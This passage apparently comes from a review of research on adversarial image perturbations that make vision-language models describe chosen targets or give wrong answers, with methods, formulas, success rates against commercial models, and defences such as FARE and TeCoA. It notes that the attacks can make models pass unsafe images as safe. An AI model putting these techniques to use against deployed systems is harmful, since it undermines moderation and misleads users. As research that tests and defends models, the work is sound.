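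It is less clear which change was responsible. Removing both the crop averaging and the auxiliary images lowered success by 19 points on GPT-6 Astra and 26 on GPT-6 Luna. But the complete method's scores differed between the main results and this test, apparently with the same settings. It scored 60% in the main results and 68% in this test on Astra, and 76% and 58% on Luna. Differences this large between runs make the smaller effects of single components unreliable.

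The perturbations were also sometimes visible. When asked to look for altered images at 16/255, participants flagged 42% of M-Attack-V2's images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27% and 7%. In a second test, people had to choose the 20 most visibly altered images out of 40, ten from each of four attacks. They chose 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of those from the Bard method, and about 30% from each version of M-Attack. Because all 40 images were perturbed and people had to choose 20, these rates show only how visible the attacks were relative to each other.

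The choice of encoders had a larger effect than any other component. With the rest of M-Attack-V2 unchanged, Zhao and colleagues tried four pairs of surrogate encoders on Claude 3.7 and got success rates of 5%, 6%, 16% and 70%. The pair that reached 70% was the weakest of the four on GPT-4o, where it succeeded 79% of the time.

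## 2025–2026: signals from other features, layers and models

M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 compare many crops of an image, but they reduce each crop to one vector from the last layer of each surrogate. The search can match that vector with a perturbation that doesn't transfer to other models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to prevent this by taking the signal from patch tokens, the inside of attention layers, earlier layers, or surrogates with different training.

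### Matching sets of patch tokens

An attacker matching the patch tokens of a target image must choose which tokens to compare. Comparing them position by position is needlessly strict, because a child on the left of the target image could just as well appear on the right of the perturbed image. Averaging all the tokens avoids this problem but loses detail.

FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the search find the pairing. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, describe its main addition as optimal transport between patch tokens. In general form, optimal transport solves

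min Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ · ( 1 − cos(pᵢ, tⱼ) )

where pᵢ is a token of the perturbed image, tⱼ a token of the target, and πᵢⱼ the share of pᵢ that goes to tⱼ. The plan π has to use up every token on both sides. Suppose there are only two tokens in each image, with these costs:

| | Child | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Token B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If each token were matched to its nearest counterpart, both would be matched to the child, and nothing in the image would have to resemble the cake. Optimal transport must match a token to the cake too. Pairing A with the child and B with the cake gives a total transport cost of 1.1, while the opposite pairing gives 0.8. Optimal transport chooses the lower total, so the next update makes A more like the cake and B more like the child.

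Nie and colleagues re-ran FOA-Attack and M-Attack with the same three CLIP encoders. On ten commercial models, the average success rate was 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack. This comparison tests each attack as a whole, so the matching step may explain only part of the gain. The gain also disappeared on question answering, where the two attacks lowered accuracy on six of the models to 29.5% and 29.3%. That is a little surprising for a signal meant to add detail, though the test counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

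### What one token contributes

Several of the same researchers had proposed a different feature in V-Attack (2025), which targets the value vectors inside attention. For token i, an attention layer computes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector, the content that token j contributes, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives it. A patch token that comes out of the layer is therefore already a mixture.

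Suppose a patch shows an apple on a desk, and each value is a single number. The apple's value is 10 and the desk's is 2, and the apple's token attends equally to both, so the output is 6. An attacker who wants an output of 4 can change the apple's value to 6, change the desk's value to −2, or shift attention until the apple's weight is 0.25. All three satisfy a signal on the output token, but only the first changes the apple's value. The other two could lose their effect on a model that distributes its attention differently. A signal on the apple's value vector rules them out.

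The title of the V-Attack paper calls these value features "disentangled", which is only partly true, because after the first layer each value vector is computed from input that earlier layers have already mixed. Nie and colleagues left V-Attack out of their 2026 comparison, so its success rate can't be compared with the others.

### Several layers at once

*SGHA-Attack* uses signals from several earlier layers as well as the last. The reasoning is that a perturbation can match the final embedding in ways specific to the surrogate, and requiring it to match the target in earlier layers too leaves fewer such ways.

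The attack's targets are the generated pictures that the surrogate scores as closest to the target sentence. At each chosen layer, the attack matches the perturbed image's class token and the mean of its patch tokens to a weighted average over those pictures. The mean discards the patches' positions, but it doesn't depend on how a victim model divides the image into patches. The attack also passes the class token and the matching text token from each chosen layer through CLIP's final projections and pulls the projected tokens together.

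The table shows the percentage of images for which a language-model judge found that the victim model had described the target. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| What the search matches | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, last layer only (MF-it) | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| One picture, last layer only (MF-ii) | 72.1 | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| Sentence, last layer and earlier layers | 78.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
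| Sentence and several pictures, last layer only | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| Sentence at the last layer, pictures at earlier layers | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| All of these | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Matching pictures at earlier layers had by far the largest effect on LLaVA, raising the rate from 27.6% to 92.9%. When the attack already used several pictures and matched them at earlier layers, also matching the sentence at earlier layers changed the results by at most one point.

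These rates are much higher than the near-zero rates Chain of Attack recorded on LLaVA-1.5, probably because of the choice of surrogate. The paper lists layer choices for three encoder sizes, which match those of the three victims, so each attack apparently ran on an encoder like the victim's own. This makes the test closer to grey-box than black-box.

The attacker had no such match on commercial models, but the gains held up reasonably well. With three CLIP encoders, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and M-Attack's crops, the full signal made GPT-4o describe the target for 79% of 100 images, compared with 47% for M-Attack alone. The rates were 67% and 45% on Gemini 2.0, and 26% and 7% on Claude 3.5. With a budget of 8/255 and a shorter search, the rate on GPT-4o fell to 20%.

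On UniDiffuser, layers spread over the upper half of the encoder worked better than the last few.

### Encoders that look at different places

An untargeted attacker has no target image to match, but depends on the surrogate in another way. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models rely on the same parts of an image. They took the 20% of patches most important to each model and measured the overlap between two models' sets as the number of patches in both divided by the number in at least one.

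The patches that LLaVA and one CLIP encoder weight most heavily overlapped by 0.112. Two random selections of 20% of the patches would overlap by about 0.11, sharing 4% of the patches out of a combined 36%. By this measure, disturbing the patches that CLIP weights most heavily targets LLaVA no better than disturbing patches at random.

A caption gave a somewhat better guide. Grad-ECLIP finds the patches that contribute most to CLIP's similarity between an image and a sentence. When the sentence was a caption, Grad-ECLIP's map overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223, so the two sets shared about 36% of their patches, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The caption hardly helped for SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. The overlap was 0.164 with Grad-ECLIP's map and 0.156 with the map from a CLIP encoder alone.

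The attack puts more of the perturbation budget on the patches that support the caption. It combines three signals: one pushes the image away from the caption, one pushes all the image's tokens away from their clean values, and one pushes the patches that match each noun away from that noun's clean average. For "a dog on a sofa", the last signal works on the dog's patches and the sofa's patches separately.

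The table shows the percentage of captions that a judge found wrong. The attack used one CLIP encoder against the open models, and three encoders with randomly varied inputs against the commercial ones.

| Victim | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5 | 66.8 |
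| GPT-5.4 | 63.7 | 81.7 |

The gain is consistent, but the two attacks may not have had the same limits on pixel changes. VT-Attack had a uniform limit, whereas in the other attack's published formula, 8/255 is the average limit over all pixels, and the limit on a single pixel can be higher. If the total change allowed were spread evenly over a quarter of the image, each pixel there could change by 32/255.

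Many of the wrong captions on open models were probably only partly wrong. Under one CLIP text encoder, the similarity between LLaVA's captions and the original images fell from 0.299 to 0.283. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an unrelated caption scored about 0.14 under the same encoder, so the average caption moved only about a tenth of the way from a good description to an unrelated one.

### Surrogates trained in different ways

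M-Attack's three surrogates are all CLIP models. They differ in size and training data, but all learned to match images with captions. A bias from that kind of training could affect all three, and adding a fourth CLIP model would not correct it.

MPCAttack, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes its signal from models trained in several different ways. According to Nie and colleagues, it uses the same three CLIP encoders, along with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and a small version of InternVL3, which generates text. The attack optimizes an image to match both a target picture and a target text.

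In their comparison, MPCAttack succeeded 64.6% of the time on the ten commercial models, well above FOA-Attack. M-Attack-V2, which used only CLIP encoders, four in all, reached 65.5%. On 14 further models, most of them open, MPCAttack was slightly ahead, at 71.5% to 69.6%. The variety of training may well help, but these two attacks differ in too many other respects to tell from this comparison. MPCAttack was faster, taking about 79 seconds per image compared with 283 for M-Attack-V2.

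### Where images and captions agree

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack returns to using only CLIP models. It is based on a claim about where in those models to find the meaning that images and text share. CLIP's training compares images and text only at the output, so most attacks have taken their signal from there.

To compare layers, Nie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Two layers may have different numbers of dimensions, and there is no reason for the first number in one to correspond to the first number in the other, so a direct comparison of their vectors is meaningless. CKA asks instead whether the layers arrange the same set of examples in the same way. Put the vectors for n examples in the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtract the average row from each. Then

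CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between two n × n tables, one of which lists how similar every pair of examples is in the first layer and the other how similar they are in the second.

Suppose a layer represents a dog, a wolf and a car by the numbers −1, −1 and 2. A second layer that gives −10, −10 and 20 arranges them the same way at a larger scale, so its CKA with the first layer is 1. A third layer that gives 2, −1 and −1 groups the wolf with the car instead. The dot product of its list with the first layer's is −3, and each list has a squared length of 6, so their CKA is (−3)²/(6 × 6) = 0.25.

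Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the last five layers. Within an encoder, the similarity between neighbouring layers near the output could exceed 0.9. Agreement between images and text was spread over a block of late layers in both encoders, and some earlier pairs of layers agreed as well as the final pair or better. The similarity between a surrogate and a victim was also not highest at the last layer.

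An attacker who uses only the final layer ignores several other layers that carry much the same meaning. A perturbation that meets the attack's objective at all of these layers is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Nie and colleagues leave out the early layers because image and text features are not yet aligned there, and they think including them would add noise.

The analysis supports the idea but doesn't establish it. It covers two open victim models and no commercial ones, and for the largest surrogate it compared fewer layers across images and text than the attack uses. CKA also compares only how layers arrange examples, so two layers can score as similar and still respond quite differently to a small change in the pixels.

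### A high average with little variation

O-Attack takes the class token at each of the late layers, which puts it at odds with the trend towards patch tokens. Like M-Attack, it gets local information from crops. For every surrogate and every crop, it computes two scores and averages each over the late layers:

image score = cos(perturbed crop, target crop)

text score = cos(perturbed crop, target caption) − cos(perturbed crop, source caption)

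The source caption describes the original image. Several captions exist for each picture, and the attack mixes their words. For each kind of score, it then looks for

max mean(scores) − λ · variance(scores)

over all surrogates and crops, and adds the two results with a weight on the text part. During the search, it also switches off random parts of the surrogates, a technique called dropout, so that one encoder behaves like many slightly different ones.

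The variance term rewards perturbations on which the surrogates agree. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.08, while three scores of 0.48 have a mean of 0.48 and no variance. With λ = 1, subtracting the variance from the mean gives totals of 0.42 and 0.48, so the search selects the even scores even though their mean is lower. The mean is still necessary because three scores of 0.1 also have no variance.

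Nie and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this preference. Let μ be the mean of the scores and σ the square root of their variance. If a victim's score is a weighted average of the surrogate scores, with weights that differ from equal ones by at most κ on a standard measure, it is at least

μ − √κ · σ

For κ = 1, the lower bound is 0.48 for the even scores but only 0.22 for the uneven ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their CKA results do not show that a commercial model behaves like a weighted average of CLIP encoders, and that the bound does not guarantee success on an unseen model.

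### The comparison on ten commercial models

The next table gives success rates (%) at a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 image pairs. An attack counts as successful if a judge similar to M-Attack's scores it above 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
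| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 79.6 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 37.6 | 51.4 | 45.5 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 58.1 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

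O-Attack comes first on all ten models. It beats the best rival by 31 points on GPT-5.4, 23 on Step 3.7 and 13 on MiniMax M3, but by only 2 to 6 points on the other seven. An attacker who could pick the better of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack for each of those seven would do nearly as well as with O-Attack.

The average also covers rather different products. The Gemini entry is Flash-Lite, a lightweight version, and the Claude entry is Sonnet 4.6. The table lists Grok 4.3, but the paper's list of model identifiers has Grok 4.1. Some of the ten models, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, although none of the attacks used those weights.

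Part of O-Attack's advantage comes from more computation. The full version took about 245 seconds per image. A version with fewer crops took 86 seconds, close to MPCAttack's 79, and succeeded 71.7% of the time on six of the models, compared with 69.7% for MPCAttack. With similar running times, the two therefore perform about equally well, though O-Attack uses fewer surrogates. With the same four surrogates as M-Attack-V2, the full version succeeded 82.2% of the time on those six models, compared with 69.2% for M-Attack-V2.

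### Smaller changes, questions and reasoning

On the same six models, lowering the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 cut O-Attack's average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%, MPCAttack's from 69.7% to 34.3%, and M-Attack's from 39.7% to 12.2%. The drop varied a lot by model. O-Attack fell from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5 but still succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5.4. These attacks evidently need changes near the upper end of what researchers call imperceptible.

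Nie and colleagues also asked the six models questions from VQA v2.0 about the original images. Average accuracy was 60.7% on clean images, 22.0% under MPCAttack and 16.1% under O-Attack. The search for the perturbation used no questions, so the perturbation carried over from description to question answering without the drop in effectiveness seen in attacks on the model's answer. However, M-Attack already lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and the attacks differ less here than in the targeted test, as expected when any wrong answer counts as a success.

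The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and the attack's success rate did not fall consistently on either model as effort increased. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% at high effort. The researchers present this as a sign that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable. If the test used about 100 images, as the whole-number rates suggest, the six-point difference could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that reasoning offered no reliable protection, which agrees with M-Attack's earlier results on o1.

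O-Attack's images also led commercial models to misjudge unsafe pictures as safe, so the risk extends to image moderation.

### Why text helps now

MF-it, the 2023 attack that matched an image directly to a sentence, transferred worse than the attack that matched it to another image. In O-Attack, however, the text part of the signal is among the most important components. The table gives average success (%) on the six commercial models.

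| Version | Late image layers | Text | Dropout | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | no | no | no | 39.7 |
| O-Attack's mean and variance only | no | no | no | 59.8 |
| With text | no | yes | no | 60.7 |
| Without text | yes | no | yes | 64.2 |
| Without dropout | yes | yes | no | 71.2 |
| Full O-Attack | yes | yes | yes | 81.4 |

Removing text from the full attack lowers its score by 17 points, while adding text to the version that uses only the last image layer raises the score by one point. Text therefore contributes little unless the attack also uses the late layers and dropout.

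Unlike in 2023, the text now accompanies a target picture instead of replacing it. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, Huang, Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of target on GPT-4o, using M-Attack's crops and surrogates. The success rate was 74% with text alone, 82% with a generated picture alone, and 92% with both. They argue that a picture of "a luggage cart topped with lots of luggage" also contains a background, which the search may copy. In one example, the victim model's description of M-Attack's image mentioned a sailboat mast and a distorted cityscape, while its description of the image made with both targets mentioned a luggage cart.

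The 74% for text alone is perhaps the more telling figure, because it shows that a text target can work with crops and several surrogates, even if it is still the weaker of the two. Matching at earlier layers also helps. In the *SGHA-Attack* ablation, matching the sentence at several layers, without a picture, raised success on LLaVA from 27.6% to 62.6%, about the same as matching a picture at the last layer. Text may have looked weak in 2023 largely because it was matched only once, for the whole image, at the last layer of one encoder.

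The two targets can also conflict. Huang and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient from the picture and the gradient from the text, and found that the two opposed each other in 15.5% of cases at the start of the search and 83.5% at the end. Their method removes the part of the picture's gradient that opposes the text's gradient, using the same projection that DeBias-Attack uses to remove a shared part. This raised the success rate from 92% to 96%. However, every success rate they report is an even number, which suggests that each was measured on 50 images, in which case the improvement would amount to two images.

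Huang and colleagues observed that the gradients from the generated picture and the sentence agree early and conflict late, and they attribute the conflict to irrelevant details in the picture. The modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors in CLIP's shared space, could also explain it. In the two-dimensional example with the dog and the sports car, the generated picture and the sentence at first both pull the dog photograph's vector sideways, towards the car. Once the vector is nearly there, the sentence pulls it mostly across the gap, away from real images, while the picture pulls it back. The gradients would therefore start to conflict late, as observed.

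If that is right, O-Attack has an advantage that its designers don't mention. Its text score subtracts the similarity to the source caption, and for vectors of length 1

cos(z, target) − cos(z, source) = z · (target − source)

where z is the vector of the perturbed crop. Whatever all text vectors have in common, including their distance from the images, cancels in the subtraction. In the example, "a sports car" at (3, 0) minus "a dog" at (0, 0) leaves (3, 0), which points along the line of real images and not across the gap. MF-it had no such subtraction.

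This is an inference from the formula, and no published test isolates it. Running O-Attack without the source caption would be a simple check. The subtraction was presumably also present when the attack used the last image layer alone, yet text added only one point there, so the late layers must contribute something of their own.

### The judge and the comparison

Nie and colleagues designed O-Attack and also ran the rival attacks, using the original implementations. They raised M-Attack's success threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, where the judge's scale requires the same subject. The stricter threshold better supports the claim that the victim model described the target. It also rarely passes an unrelated description, since Chain of Attack averaged only 0.6% across the ten models.

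The judge is instructed to ignore fine detail and to be generous with partial matches. This can let through answers that name the target's subject but keep part of the original image, as some of the published examples show. When the original was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field, Claude described sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. When the original was a toy fire engine and the target was geese, several models reported geese beside a colourful dock. The tests do not include M-Attack's keyword measure, which counts details, so it is hard to say how complete the typical success was.

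O-Attack and FOA-Attack ranked in the same order at most pass marks between 0.1 and 0.9. Nie and colleagues did not publish the same check for M-Attack-V2 or MPCAttack, the two closest rivals.

M-Attack's results on GPT-4o at 16/255 illustrate how far a success rate depends on who ran the test and how:

| Who ran M-Attack | Criterion | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its designers, 100 images | Judge's score above 0.3 | 95 |
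| Its designers, 1,000 images | Judge's score above 0.3 | 86.8 |
| Its designers, 1,000 images | Judge's score above 0.5 | 61.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Judge's score above 0.3 | 82 |
| *SGHA-Attack* | Judge finds a match with the target text | 47 |

Every row nominally reports the same attack on a victim with the same name. Grounding-Driven Attack's 81.7% on GPT-5.4 can't be ranked against O-Attack's 77.2% either, because the first figure counts any wrong caption as a success and the second requires the target's subject.

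The component tests are less reliable than the main comparison. Nearly all the reduced versions of O-Attack have whole-number success rates on each model, so they were probably tested on about 100 images, while the full attack's figures come from 1,000. With 100 images, a single rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The loss from removing text is too large and too consistent across models to be noise, but the true effect of adding text to the last-layer version, measured as a one-point gain, could be a gain or loss of several points. Every version of O-Attack in the table includes the variance term, so the tests don't measure what that term adds. The increase from M-Attack's 39.7% to 59.8% could come largely from averaging over several crops, which had already helped M-Attack-V2.

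Nie and colleagues tried four dropout settings on the six commercial models and adopted the best one. The other three scored between 72.7% and 75.8%. Choosing a setting on the same models used for the final score tends to inflate that score, so the four commercial models outside those tests are a fairer test. O-Attack averaged 70.6% on them, about ten points above M-Attack-V2's 60.1%. Its lead on the 14 further models was similar.

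## 2022–2026: what defences train against

Adversarial training, the best-established defence, contains an attack of its own. In each round the defender perturbs the training images to raise some loss L, then adjusts the encoder's weights θ to lower that loss on the perturbed images:

min over θ  Σᵢ  max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε  L( E_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) )

The defender therefore also has to choose a supervision signal. The encoder learns to resist perturbations generated with that signal, but an attacker can use a different signal.

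### TeCoA: class names as the signal

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, trained CLIP's vision encoder in this way. Their method, TeCoA, turns each class name k into a sentence tₖ, such as "A photo of a dog". For an image of class y, the loss is

−log [ exp cos( E(x + δ), T(t_y) ) / Σₖ exp cos( E(x + δ), T(tₖ) ) ]

This loss has the same form as CLIP's, with class names in place of captions. During training, the attack alters each image so that its embedding moves towards the wrong class names, and the weight update moves it back towards the correct one. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

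*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two faults in this signal. It covers only a fixed list of names, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also uses the cosine, which ignores length. The encoder could double the length of an embedding without changing the loss, but a model like LLaVA uses embeddings without normalising their length, and its projector was trained on the original ones.

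### FARE: the original embedding as the signal

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and uses the loss

‖ E_θ(x + δ) − E₀(x) ‖²

The training attack is an untargeted attack on the class token, measured by squared distance. The weight update moves the perturbed image's embedding back toward where the original encoder put the clean image. If the loss gets close to zero, the new encoder also embeds clean images almost as the old one did, so it can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the projector or language model.

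They also prove that the change in an image's cosine similarity to any sentence is at most

2 · ‖ E_θ(x) − E₀(x) ‖ / ‖ E₀(x) ‖

If an embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any sentence changes by at most 0.1. The bound also applies to sentences that never appeared in training, which TeCoA's loss does not cover.

Both methods are cheap. Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP.

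### What robustness costs, and what it buys

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the whole model through the output loss, using the combination of searches described earlier. The attacker had the new encoder's weights. In the table, the number after each name is the budget used in training, and the classification column gives the average result on 13 datasets not used in training.

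| Encoder | COCO CIDEr, clean | At 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | At 4/255 | Classification, clean | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

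FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly on clean images. At the larger training budget, LLaVA loses 13 CIDEr points with FARE and 27 with TeCoA. The loss is worse on tasks that need fine detail. Accuracy on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image, falls from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and to 20.7% with TeCoA. Under attack, the two perform about equally on question answering and classification.

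The results also support the first objection to TeCoA. On a set of car models, which ImageNet's class names cover poorly, TeCoA's accuracy is 37.9%, compared with 63.8% for FARE and 77.9% for the original CLIP. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA is more robust than FARE, with a robust accuracy of 44.3% against 33.3% at 4/255.

The defence looks far stronger against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write one of six chosen texts, testing each text on 25 images with 10,000 rounds of search. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with either encoder trained at that budget. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 2%. But an attack that only aims to make the output wrong can still cut the COCO score with FARE by 60% at the same budget.

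### Does a protected class token protect the patch tokens?

FARE's loss involves only the class token, while LLaVA's language model receives patch tokens from the layer before the last. This mismatch is a concern because FARE's loss would not reflect an attack like the one in the earlier example, which changed three of the four patches but left the summary at 3.2.

Training that makes the class token less sensitive will probably also make the patch tokens that LLaVA uses less sensitive. The last layer computes the class token partly from those patch tokens, and each layer applies the same weights to every token.

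Schlarmann and colleagues considered including all the tokens in the loss, but reported that this took more memory and computation and "did not yield improvements" in early experiments. Those experiments came before VEAttack, which pushes patch tokens directly away from their clean values. Mei and colleagues later ran VEAttack on the two robust encoders, both trained at 4/255. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, and its rows show which encoder the attacker used to make the images.

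| Images optimised on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |

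When the attacker uses the victim's own encoder, LLaVA falls to 3.7 with standard CLIP and to 48.6 with FARE. Training on the class token therefore protects the patch tokens considerably, even when the perturbation limit is twice the one used in training. VEAttack at 8/255 also did less harm to FARE than the output loss did at 4/255, which left it at 40.9, so the patch tokens don't seem to be an obvious weakness in the defence.

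However, 48.6 is too high an estimate of the protection. Images optimised on TeCoA lower the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, much further than images optimised on FARE itself. An attacker who has FARE's weights should be able to do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the search on FARE missed perturbations within the budget that do much more damage. The same happens with OpenFlamingo, which with FARE scores 36.4 on images optimised on FARE and 22.6 on images optimised on TeCoA.

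If we take the lowest score in each column, FARE's lead over TeCoA disappears. LLaVA scores 25.1 with one and 25.3 with the other. FARE still gives better captions on clean images, but this experiment provides no good evidence that its signal protects patch tokens better than TeCoA's class names do.

(Mei and colleagues' text says that FARE and TeCoA improve the average score over CLIP by 42.9 and 39.3. The table implies about 39 and 19.)

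A proper test would compare two encoders trained identically, except that one applies FARE's loss to the class token and the other applies it to all the tokens. It would attack both encoders through the patch tokens and through the output loss, using several starting points and surrogates, and keep only the worst result for each image.

### Robust encoders as surrogates

Schlarmann and colleagues found that images optimised on LLaVA with standard CLIP had no effect on LLaVA with FARE, and concluded that transfer attacks no longer worked. In Mei and colleagues' off-diagonal figures, transfer attacks also fail when the attacker's surrogate is standard CLIP, but they work when the surrogate is robust.

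Adversarial images optimised on FARE, a robust encoder, also work on models that have no robust encoder. MiniGPT-4 scores 55.2 under images optimised on standard CLIP but only 8.9 under images optimised on FARE. Qwen-VL's score, which barely changed under the CLIP images, drops from 138.5 to 101.4 under the FARE images. Releasing a robust encoder therefore helps those who use it, but also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking models without one.

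Mei and colleagues' explanation is that faint, fine-grained noise is enough to fool standard CLIP by exploiting quirks specific to that model, so the search stops once it finds such noise. FARE resists this noise, which forces the search to make larger changes to what the features mean, and other models share those features. As evidence, they plot how far the patch tokens move during the search. Images optimised on FARE cause the largest and earliest movement on standard CLIP, while images optimised on CLIP cause hardly any on FARE.

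The second half of that evidence is convincing, but the first half doesn't fit the caption scores well. If FARE's images distort CLIP's tokens more than CLIP's own images do, they should also do more damage to LLaVA with CLIP. They do much less, leaving its score at 38.7 rather than 3.7. Either how far the tokens move is a poor guide to the damage, as the comparison of distance measures in VEAttack already suggested, or this account is incomplete. It also doesn't explain why TeCoA is the better surrogate for all three versions of LLaVA, and FARE for the three models with other encoders.

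Three experiments would help:

- Schlarmann and colleagues released encoders trained at 2/255 as well as 4/255. If robustness drives the transfer, images from the second kind should transfer better than images from the first.
- Both robust encoders had extra training on ImageNet, which standard CLIP did not. An encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet without any attack would show whether the extra data explains part of the result.
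- Blurring the perturbations slightly would remove fine-grained noise. If the explanation is right, images optimised on CLIP should lose most of their effect and images optimised on FARE should keep theirs.

### Captions, attention and larger datasets

Later defences mostly keep the class token and change what they compare it with. PMG-AFT adds a second term to TeCoA's loss to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* uses a map of the image regions that the model connects with the text. It trains the model so that its map for a perturbed image matches the original model's map for the clean one, and reports a gain of 9.58% in accuracy under attack over the best earlier method. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the class templates with better descriptions of each image.

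Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine captions with FARE's signal. Their method, DAFT, minimises

max( 0, cos(z, wrong caption) − cos(z, right caption) + a ) + γ · ‖ z − E₀(x) ‖²

where z is the embedding of the perturbed image, a is a margin and γ a weight. The wrong caption is whichever other caption in the batch is closest to z. Choosing the least similar one instead left the encoder with almost no robustness, because the loss was already near zero and the training had nothing to correct.

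They trained all the methods on COCO and attacked LLaVA through the output loss. The table shows what each part of the signal contributes at 2/255, averaged over two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

| Training signal | Captions, CIDEr | Questions, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Original embedding only (FARE) | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Both (DAFT) | 41.5 | 30.1 |

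Most of the protection comes from the FARE component. The captions add two CIDEr points and one point of accuracy under attack, but lower CIDEr by about two points on clean images. The paper reports that replacing captions with class names lowers the scores to 26.3 and 25.9, and presents this as proof that captions are the better text. But those two scores and the classification score are identical to the paper's results for PMG-AFT. The class-name row is probably PMG-AFT itself, which differs from DAFT in more than the choice of text.

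Wang and colleagues' main tests use an attack signal that DAFT's training did not use, which counts in the method's favour. An attack on the patch tokens would be a harder test, since neither part of DAFT's loss uses them.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) returns to CLIP's original objective. Its method, AdvFLYP, perturbs all the images in a batch of web image-caption pairs together to raise the batch's contrastive loss, whereas earlier methods perturbed each image separately. Perturbing them together matters because the loss compares every image with every caption in the batch. Moving a picture of a dog towards "a red car" weakens the dog's match with its own caption and also makes the real car picture harder to pick out for its caption. In classification tests at 1/255, both robustness and clean accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew to a million pairs.

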